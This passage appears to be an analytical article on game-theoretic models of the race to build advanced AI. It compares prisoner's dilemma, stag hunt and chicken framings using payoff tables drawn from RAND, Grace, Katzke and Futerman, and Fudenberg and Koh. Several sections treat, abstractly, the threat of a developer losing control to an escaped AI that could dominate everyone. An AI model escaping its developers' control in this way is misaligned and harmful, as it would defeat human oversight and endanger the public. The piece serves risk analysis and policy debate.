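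Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the teams' skills can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 3, where skill matters more than corner-cutting, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's skill, about 15% if each knows only its own, and about 30% if both know both. Teams that discover they are close in skill have a strong reason to cut corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes an opposite effect, in which rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less.

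### RAND's two games

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more conditional result than the title suggests. In their model, two players choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower player still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Both players also lose c if either accelerates.

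The table gives the resulting payoffs, with an example in which A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%.

| Payoff | Formula | If c = 10 | If c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: accelerate alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 40 |
| R: both keep to the baseline | (A + B) / 2 | 60 | 60 |
| P: both accelerate | (A + B) / 2 − c | 50 | 20 |
| S: keep to the baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 0 |

With c at 10 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and with c at 40 it is a stag hunt. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever:

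**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The left side, 20 in the example, is what a player expects to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If c is larger than this, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

The way the model assigns risk makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Both players lose all of c as soon as one accelerates, even if the cautious player wins. So once a rival accelerates, a player adds no danger by accelerating too, and lowers its chance at the prize by refusing. The claim that slowing alone doesn't make the world safer is an assumption of this model.

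That assumption suits some dangers better than others. Abraham and colleagues include conflict between great powers in c, and a race could cause such a conflict no matter who won. The danger of an uncontrollable AI depends more on who builds it. If the players lost c only when the winner had accelerated, the example would be a prisoner's dilemma for c below about 27, a stag hunt between 27 and 80, and a harmony game above 80. Above 80, a player would hold back even if its rival raced, because it would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and its win would avoid the loss of c.

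### Companies or countries?

Abraham and colleagues begin with technology companies racing to build AGI, but the players in their model are countries, and they assume that each country decides for its companies. They also say that Armstrong and colleagues model countries' choices, although the players in that model are development teams.

Arguments for and against racing often concern countries too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who was writing about the American and Chinese governments in 2024 when he called the hope of an international treaty on safety "fanciful". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that an actor, usually the US government, should race out of national self-interest. They think supporters of this view underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits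 and neglect the alternatives.

Companies and countries may face different payoffs. A government may fear that coming second would leave it militarily weaker for good, whereas a company that comes second may still have a profitable business. A government could also impose one limit on all the companies in its country, but no authority could do the same to the United States and China. Two American companies could therefore be in a stag hunt with each other while their government is in a prisoner's dilemma with China's. The race with China would still affect the companies, since a limit on them wouldn't slow Chinese companies, and a government that wants to stay ahead may not want its own companies to slow down.

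### Competition among firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance of "doom" (the paper's term) but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

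Each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI unless the number of firms exceeds a critical level, in which case they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This is close to the usual account of the AI race, because the firms would be better off without the race but none gains by leaving it.

Whether richer firms are safer depends on the same cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the cutoff, they also spend enough of the extra money on safety to make AGI less likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above the cutoff, extra resources make catastrophe more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

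According to UChicago Harris, if one company in this model can convincingly commit to a slower, safer pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In a simple two-choice prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, competitors would still race. Gan finds that whether competitors slow down depends on the size of the prize. When companies start at equal speeds and one slows a little, the others slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a surviving company's value, and speed up if it is small.

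The effect of more competitors is also uncertain. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. But *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose unsafe activity threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless.

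### The five factors in 2026

Askell and colleagues think five factors make cooperation more likely. Only two of them can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because only those two change R, the payoff when both companies cooperate, or T, the payoff for defecting when the other cooperates. Two others can produce chicken, a game in which each company wants to do the opposite of what its rival does.

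| Factor | What changes | Effect on a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | more confidence that the rival will hold back | none |
| Shared upside | higher R | stag hunt once R is above T |
| Low advantage | lower T | stag hunt once T is below R |
| Low exposure | higher S | chicken once S is above P |
| Shared downside | lower P | chicken once P is below S |

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The audits may reassure a company that its rivals are taking precautions, but they give it little reason to think that anyone has slowed down.

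The companies would gain a great deal from holding back together if the danger is as large as Gan assumes. In that scenario, a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is weak evidence of what the companies expect. Bueno de Mesquita thinks some firms may favor regulation because a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure on them. If so, those firms prefer holding back together (R) to racing together (P), as players do in both games. They may still prefer racing while others hold back (T) to R.

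A company that slows a little may lose less than people suppose. In Gan's scenario, a company that halves the share of its computing power used for research reaches the goal after 22 months instead of 18. The delay is this short partly because the company's total computing power keeps growing. If two rivals continue at full speed, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 27%. But Gan leaves out income earned along the way, so these figures don't account for customers or investors who might leave in the meantime.

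**Low advantage.** Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because a small increase in speed can change who leads. Gan's three companies start level, the worst case in this respect. Public opinion might reduce the reward for racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. But if the public blames the whole industry, a company that raced suffers no more than one that held back.

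Some leaders of AI companies have warned publicly of catastrophe, so they may think that the payoff when everyone races (P) is low. But mutual restraint would be stable only if each company believed that racing alone was dangerous enough to bring its payoff (T) below the payoff from mutual restraint (R).

So the case for a dilemma depends mainly on how valuable a lead is and how much danger a company adds by pursuing it. The evidence from 2026 on both questions is limited.

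### How much does the winner take?

Many of the results above depend on a large reward for coming first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no such reward in AI. Companies that arrive later can build on the leader's research, learn from its experience in the market and wait until regulations are clearer. The race may also have no finishing line, though companies would still have some reason to hurry to stay ahead.

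Small changes in this assumption can have large effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger entirely by making complete safety an equilibrium. The teams still want to win, but each now gets half as much from a rival's success as from its own.

The results of Gan's scenario also depend on how much a lead improves a company's chance of winning the prize. In the main version, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance. If a lead counts for half as much, the companies put about 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the prize doesn't depend on speed, the chance of catastrophe is 12%. Gan set the value of a lead in the main version so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The scenario therefore shows how much a lead would have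 to matter to explain such a race, but not whether it matters that much.

Income earned before AGI arrives can also support restraint. Abraham and colleagues consider a version of their game in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and each player commits to one pace until then. If each player earns more in the meantime when all are careful than it would by accelerating alone, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even when the final prize outweighs the danger. This is more likely the longer AGI takes. Customers who pay for reliable products could create this incentive, at least for the kinds of safety they can observe.

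People who see a prisoner's dilemma can reply that the winner need not take everything. A company only has to gain more from racing while the others hold back than it loses from the added danger.

### When speed and risk produce a dilemma

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked which combinations of speed and risk lead developers to act against their collective interest. In their model, developers who ignore safety move faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but may lose everything in a disaster. Strategies that earn more per round of development spread because other developers copy them.

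If the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, the result depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, everyone does better by racing, and they race. When it is high, everyone does better by being safe, and safety usually spreads. When it is in between, in the "dilemma zone", racing spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

These zones follow from the payoffs. Let v be a racing developer's speed, as a multiple of the safe speed, times its chance of avoiding disaster. If two safe developers get 1 each (R), two racing developers get v each (P). A developer that races against a safe one gets 2v (T), because it wins the whole prize instead of half, and the safe one gets almost nothing (S). At a racing speed of 1.5 times the safe speed, this gives four cases.

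| Chance of disaster from racing | Game | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| below 33% | deadlock | "innovation" |
| 33% to 67% | prisoner's dilemma | "dilemma" |
| 67% to 78% | stag hunt in which racing is risk-dominant | "dilemma" |
| above 78% | stag hunt in which holding back is risk-dominant | "compliance" |

Part of the dilemma zone is therefore a stag hunt, where racing spreads only because developers lack confidence in one another.

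Han and colleagues warn that regulation would not help in the compliance zone and could do harm in the innovation zone. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which omits harm to anyone else, so a race that is good for every developer could still be bad for the public.

The deadlock at low risk also depends on counting payoffs per round, so that a prize that comes 1.5 times as fast is worth 1.5 times as much. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 50% and a stag hunt at any risk above 50%. The 50% threshold depends on the faster developer taking the whole prize.

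With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because at least one developer is more likely to ignore safety and win. If the prize is far away and income along the way matters more, safe strategies usually spread, and developers in the dilemma zone would earn more by taking more risks.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less conflict when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. But its simulations involved at least a hundred players, and the frontier race has only a handful, most of which compete directly with one another.

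## How dangerous must AI be for the race to become a stag hunt?

The race becomes a stag hunt once a frontier developer would be worse off racing alone than if nobody raced. That could happen if the developer might lose control of the AI it builds. The probability required depends on how bad losing control would be compared with the value of winning. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt in a simple model when the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%.

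### When the winner may lose control

*The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts a missile with an AI that escapes its developer's control. The missile mainly harms the enemy, and its owner has to fear only retaliation, while the escaped AI would threaten its developer as much as the rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point about countries in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A state might hope to dominate the others with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but a superintelligence that escaped could dominate them all.

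*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three races to show how this danger changes the game. In the first, an ordinary arms race, weapons cost 1 to build, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other side has, which is worth 10. In the second, the "suicide race", both sides lose 10 if anyone builds. In the third, building is equally likely to lead to either result, so each payoff is the average of the payoffs in the first two races.

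| Chance of doom if anyone builds | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | stag hunt |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | harmony |

With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt if the chance of doom is between 45% and 90%. At 50%, a side should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that the other will. Grace made up the payoffs for illustration and scored doom as no worse than losing to the other side, which is one reason the chance of doom must be so high before the game becomes a stag hunt.

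Companies are racing anyway, but that doesn't show that they have to. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities rushing to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks racing is rational even for people who fear AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to strike back deters an attack. Ash argues that building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that holds back cannot retaliate if its rival builds a safe AGI. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

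### The turning point

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, checks Ash's figure with a model of two sides. It uses three quantities:

- q is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both sides.
- W is the value of winning with an AI that stays under control. Losing to such an AI is worth −W.
- −D is the value of a catastrophe.

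If neither side races, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. The first AI to arrive settles the matter, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- R = 0
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

W does not appear in P because two racers are equally likely to gain W and to lose it. For any q between 0 and 1, P is above S and R is above P, as in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Which of the two it is depends on T. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when T is below 0, which happens when:

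**q > W / (W + D)**

In the table's three cases, W is 1 and D is 9, so the turning point is 10%. The payoffs and confidence thresholds are calculated from the post's model.

| q | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 15% | −0.50 | 0 | −1.35 | −2.20 | stag hunt | 63% |
| 30% | −2.00 | 0 | −2.70 | −3.40 | stag hunt | 26% |

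Ash's figure of 50% is right only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 1% chance of catastrophe.

The post describes a ratio of nine as conservative, because a catastrophe here means permanent loss of control over the future and probably extinction. A commenter objected that the gain from winning could exceed the loss from extinction if the winner could use the resources of the universe as it pleased, which would put the turning point above 50%. Nobody can measure this ratio, and plausible values lead to opposite answers. According to Grace's 2022 article, the typical machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. With a ratio of nine, a developer who agreed with that estimate would be in a prisoner's dilemma, or at the edge of one. With a ratio of 99, the same developer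 would be in a stag hunt with a confidence threshold of 19% or less.

### How much trust would restraint need?

Just above the turning point, mutual restraint is an equilibrium that only an almost fully trusting developer would choose. In the post's model, the confidence threshold works out as:

**threshold = (1 − q)W / (qD)**

The confidence a developer needs in its rival's restraint before holding back itself is 100% at the turning point and falls as the danger grows. Restraint becomes risk-dominant when this threshold drops below 50%, which happens when q is above 2W / (2W + D). If W is 1 and D is 9, q must be above about 18%. If q is between 10% and 18%, a developer with no idea what its rival will do should race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

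Ash also stresses how terrible it would be to lose. As the post notes, this can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer compares T with R assuming that its rival holds back, in which case it can't lose the race. But the more a developer fears losing, the more it has to trust its rival before it holds back itself. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, at −9 instead of −1, the threshold rises from 63% to 89% when q is 15%, and from 26% to 64% when q is 30%. A developer could agree that AI is very dangerous, prefer that nobody build it, and still reasonably race out of fear of its rival.

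*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes such a case between countries. In its example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. Holding back would be safer only if the United States were more than 90% confident that China would also hold back.

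### The case from national survival

Katzke and Futerman nonetheless think that the race between countries is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. On this view, superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that each assumption also makes the race dangerous:

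- A nuclear power that expected a rival to gain such an advantage might attack before the project was finished.
- An AI able to overwhelm every army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped. To gain such a lead over other AI systems, it would probably have to improve very fast, which would make it harder to control.
- If the government kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy.

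In the LessWrong model, anything that makes the prize larger may also raise q and D, so a bigger prize is not enough to show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their view with payoffs that, in the order that fits their text, are T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. These payoffs give a threshold of only 11%, but they chose the numbers to show what a trust dilemma looks like and did not estimate them.

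The argument is weaker for companies. Loss of control threatens a company's leaders as much as anyone. But one American company is unlikely to bomb another's data centers, and leaders who would gain unchecked power may not count that as a loss.

*Against racing to AGI* also concerns countries and ends with a stag hunt. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, then changes three of the payoffs one at a time. It lowers P to 1 because a race is dangerous, lowers T to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else, and raises R to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperating and of deterring rivals from racing. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

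The first of these changes makes mutual racing worse but can't remove the temptation to race alone. After the second, the payoff from racing alone (T) equals the payoff from mutual restraint (R), so racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. The game becomes a stag hunt only with the last change, which depends on what cooperation could achieve. But racing alone is also dangerous. If the paper had subtracted even a little from T for that danger, the game would have been a stag hunt after the second change, without any extra benefit from cooperation.

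### Would a rival believe a promise to hold back?

In the LessWrong model, a developer that means to race wants its rival to hold back unless catastrophe is certain. T exceeds P by (1 − q)W, because a lone racer is certain to win, while two racers have an even chance each and face the same danger. A promise to hold back is self-committing once q passes the turning point, but because T exceeds P, it is not self-signalling. T is also above P in Grace's race with a 50% chance of doom, in Katzke and Futerman's example and in the final table of *Against racing to AGI*. Aumann's argument that such a promise carries no information therefore applies even if everyone agrees that AI is extremely dangerous.

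How much a promise must reveal depends on q. Suppose A begins 50% confident that B will hold back, W is 1 and D is 9. When q is 5%, no promise is enough. When q is 15%, A needs to be 63% confident that B will hold back, so by Bayes' rule a sincere company would have to be 1.7 times as likely to make the promise as an insincere one. In Aumann's example, it had to be seven times as likely. When q is 30%, A should hold back without any promise. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the required ratio is 8.5 when q is 15% and 1.75 when q is 30%.

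A promise to hold back can therefore make the most difference when AI is dangerous enough that developers wouldn't be tempted to break the promise, but not so dangerous that they would hold back without it. This range is wider when losing the race would be worse.

Katzke and Futerman mention that whoever goes back on a public statement could lose credibility. This would change the payoffs, so the statement would no longer be cheap talk. They doubt that any realistic commitment between countries could change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. A company might fear for its reputation more than a country does, but it would have to weigh its reputation against the value of winning.

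### Four changes to the model

The 10% turning point depends on what the model assumes about waiting, losing, and the source of the danger. The table shows how the game varies with q when only one assumption changes at a time. These results are also calculated from the post's payoffs, with W = 1 and D = 9 except in the last row.

| Change | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
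| none | never | below 10% | above 10% | never |
| waiting costs each side 0.5 | below 6% | 6% to 15% | above 15% | never |
| losing costs nothing | below 5% | 5% to 10% | above 10% | never |
| each racer's AI may cause a catastrophe | never | below 10% | 10% to 11% | above 11% |
| catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (D = 1) | never | below 50% | above 50% | never |

### What waiting costs

In the model, both sides get 0 if neither races, which assumes the world loses nothing by going without advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* lists what people hope to gain from it, including cures for diseases, slower aging and much faster economic growth. If these matter to the developers, R is below 0, and the danger has to be greater before restraint becomes attractive. At low levels of danger, both would rather race than wait, which makes the game a deadlock.

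Some people also think that waiting would do little for safety, because researchers need more capable AI systems to study and to help with the work. *Against racing to AGI* replies that a race leaves less time for this research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use and study AI at each level of capability. And more capable AI can't do much to speed up some other things that safety requires, such as passing laws or negotiating agreements between governments.

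A pause might also only postpone the race. Suppose that both companies hold back until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to 5%, and then both race. R, the payoff when both hold back, falls from 0 to −0.45, the value of that later race, and the stag hunt starts at a 14.5% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%. Each company also needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back itself. If the danger today is 15%, the confidence it needs rises from 63% to 94%. If the danger is 30%, it rises only from 26% to 31%. The case for holding back is therefore much stronger if the developers expect to use the time to make AI far safer than it is now.

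### More than one winner

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that a small lead may be worth little, and that to dominate a rival, one side might need AI many steps ahead. Such a lead would be hard to keep, since rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centers. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.2 while D stays at 9, the turning point falls from 10% to about 2%.

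The model also assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. That assumption may fit two hostile countries, but the leaders of a company that comes second might be glad of the cures that the winner's AI discovers. If losing does no harm, two companies that think the danger is below about 5% are in a deadlock, because each expects to gain from the race on average. The race still becomes a stag hunt once they think the danger has reached 10%.

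But if several companies develop very capable AI, each might lose control of its own. In the original model, a second racer adds no danger because only the winner's AI matters. In a discussion below the post, its author accepts that harmony becomes possible if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. An extreme version assumes that each racer's AI has an independent chance q of causing one, and that no winner can prevent it. P then becomes −(2q − q²)D, and the stag hunt almost disappears. Once q is above about 11%, a second racer loses more from the added danger than it gains from a chance of winning, so it should hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

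That version probably overstates the extra danger. If two companies use similar methods, their AI systems may fail for the same reason or not at all, so the second racer adds less risk and the race is a stag hunt over a wider range of risk levels. But the calculation shows that a company's reason to race against a racing rival depends heavily on believing that its own choice won't change whether the harm happens.

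### Whether it matters who wins

If the danger depends on how careful the winner is, a careful developer makes the world safer by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of two states. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but may still win, in which case there is no catastrophe.

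Suppose the states are equally capable, losing safely is worth nothing, and racing raises a state's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 82%. By the paper's formulas, the game is a stag hunt if a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that range, it is a harmony game. If racing raises the chance of winning to only 68%, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. At the same 15% danger, the LessWrong model gives a stag hunt only when this ratio of harm to benefit is above 5.7, and it never gives a harmony game.

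The outcome can change when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both moved at the same pace, and a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It happens because the leader gains little from speed, while the laggard has little chance of winning without it. The leader would keep a promise of restraint but could not rely on one from the laggard.

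Grace describes a case in which a developer does better by working on safety even though its rival is racing and AI is fairly safe, with a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of settling into a mediocre future. The developer gives up an even chance of being first when it moves from no safety work to full safety work, but the rival can use half of what the developer learns. In Grace's model, the added safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace says such models are flawed and mainly show how easily the answer can change.

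Developers may overestimate their own care. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would. In the LessWrong model, suppose that A puts the danger at 5% if it wins and 30% if B wins. A's payoffs are then T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −1.45 and S = −3.4, so A does better by racing whatever B does. If B thinks the same about A, both will race, although each sees a 30% chance that the other would destroy the world if it won.

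A company racing alone may also have time to be careful, but it would lose that time if its rival raced too. If the danger is 5% when one company races and 20% when both do, each company wants to race only if the other holds back. This is a game of chicken, in which a company that promises to hold back gives its rival a reason to race.

Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the papers with Rendall and with Roussel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. Two authors of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Readers can check the formulas regardless of who wrote them, but the choice of what to include in them affects the result.

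### Whose gains and losses count

A high value of D is easiest to defend when it includes everyone who might die and all the generations that would never live. The people who run AI companies may not count the losses this way. Grace notes in the Time essay that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people, but may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. Grace's 2022 article adds that some may have a more personal motive. If AI could greatly extend human life, a delay that made little difference to later generations could mean death for people alive today.

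For someone who thinks only of their own life, a catastrophe may be only as bad as winning is good. The turning point is then 50%. If waiting also lowers their payoff by 0.5, because they expect to die before the benefits arrive, the stag hunt starts only at 75%. Below 50%, two leaders who felt this way would be in a deadlock, in which each would prefer both racing to both waiting. The public has more to lose and less to win, so it could see the same race as a disaster.

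*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) presents this conflict in a table that ranks the outcomes for two developers and for humanity as a third player. Mutual restraint is best for humanity but only second best for each developer, which would rather race alone. The essay calls this a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually leaves fewer fish for everyone, including those who cheat, but a lead in AI doesn't run out in that way.

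The ranking assumes that a lone racer is likely to keep control. According to the essay itself, if racing makes loss of control likely, the racer's best outcome may be close to its worst, and the game moves towards a stag hunt. That change depends on what developers believe about the danger, since a company that wrongly expects to keep control will still be tempted to race. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore make restraint possible more effectively than a promise could, if the people who decide how fast to go believe it.

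## What changes when rivals can watch and answer each other?

Frontier developers choose between racing and holding back with every new model, and they can see some of what their rivals have done. A company considering breaking a promise to hold back has to weigh what it would gain before its rivals notice against what it would lose after they respond. If it cares enough about the future and its rivals notice soon enough, a prisoner's dilemma can take on the incentives of a stag hunt, even though nobody enforces the promise.

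### A prisoner's dilemma that repeats

Suppose A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, with no fixed last round. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It is below 1 if the companies are impatient or the game might end before the next round.

B follows a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger: it holds back until A races, and then races forever. Let δ be 0.75. If A always holds back, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.75) = 12 in total. If A races, it gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, which is worth 4 + 6 = 10. A therefore holds back, although racing would earn more in any single round. In general, B's threat deters A if:

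**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

With these payoffs, δ must be at least one half. B's threat is credible because racing is B's best response if it expects A to keep racing.

Each round has the same payoffs as before, but the companies now choose between plans for the whole game. The table gives the average payoff per round when δ is 0.75, with later rounds counting for less.

| | B uses the grim trigger | B always races |
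|---|---|---|
| **A uses the grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 1.75, 2.5 |
| **A always races** | 2.5, 1.75 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt with a confidence threshold of one third. For these payoffs the threshold is (1 − δ) / δ, so it falls to 11% when δ is 0.9 and rises to 67% when δ is 0.6. Repetition makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because always racing is still an equilibrium for both companies.

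The threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation if both companies know which round is last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both race. Because they will race in the last round anyway, neither can be punished for racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI race could have such a round if one company came so close to a decisive lead that its rivals could no longer hurt it.

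Slow detection has a similar effect. If B needs k rounds to notice a breach, A gets 4 in each of them, and the threat deters A only if δ^k is at least one half. When δ is 0.75, A keeps its word if B notices within two rounds, but not if B needs three. When δ is 0.9, A keeps its word if B notices within six rounds.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

In AI, a lead can last and safety research advances, whereas every round of a repeated game is the same. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with both features. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

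Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster may strike, can grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Pacing means developing at speed g, the rate at which safety improves.

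Which outcomes are stable depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make endless mutual racing, starting at the threshold, worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

- **(1 − g)(α − β)** is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the effective hazard is lower than this, the growth is worth the danger, and permanent pacing by two level firms is not an equilibrium.
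- **(1 − g)α** is the profit growth that a firm gives up if it alone slows from racing to pacing. If the effective hazard is higher than this, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will.

Between the cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria.

The paper's main example has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. To see what watching contributes, suppose instead that two level firms on the threshold must each commit forever to racing or pacing. The hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at the example's rate of 3. The paper's formulas then give T = 0.417, R = 0.400, P = 0.345 and S = 0.256, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The same calculation for other hazards gives the middle column below.

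| Constant hazard | If the firms commit once | If each sees and answers the other at once |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | deadlock | level firms race |
| 0.5 to 1 | prisoner's dilemma | racing and pacing are both stable |
| above 1 | stag hunt | pacing is stable, and a leader would slow even against a racer |

In the middle row, watching turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. A firm that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival speeds up immediately, so it gets P instead of T, and P is worse than R. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the threat to race forever after any departure can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

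Watching rivals can't help in the top row, because firms in a deadlock don't both want to slow down. In the bottom row, danger makes a firm want to slow down only if it is ahead. If two firms are level, one slowing down would make no one safer, because the other would still push the frontier forward.

### When the leader slows first

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader starts on the safety threshold and the follower starts 0.10 behind. The hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and slowing first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. A leader who is sure its rival will never slow should therefore race from the start.

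But slowing is only 1.5% worse than racing in this case, because the leader soon finds out what its rival is doing. If the follower instead starts pacing when it catches up, the value of slowing under the same formulas is 0.3699, about 7% more than racing. The leader should therefore slow if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to join it. This is much less than the 87.5% confidence a player needed in Aumann's stag hunt, where the player couldn't reverse a mistake.

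If the frontier is already far above the threshold, firms race instead of pacing themselves, because pacing would mean forgoing growth for a long time and living with the danger anyway. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. One unit is the time it takes two racing firms' profits to grow 2.7-fold. If that takes a year, the firms would accept a pause of at most about six weeks.

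Faster safety research, more patience and a greater hazard all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but it lets firms that pace grow faster, and in the model this second effect matters more.

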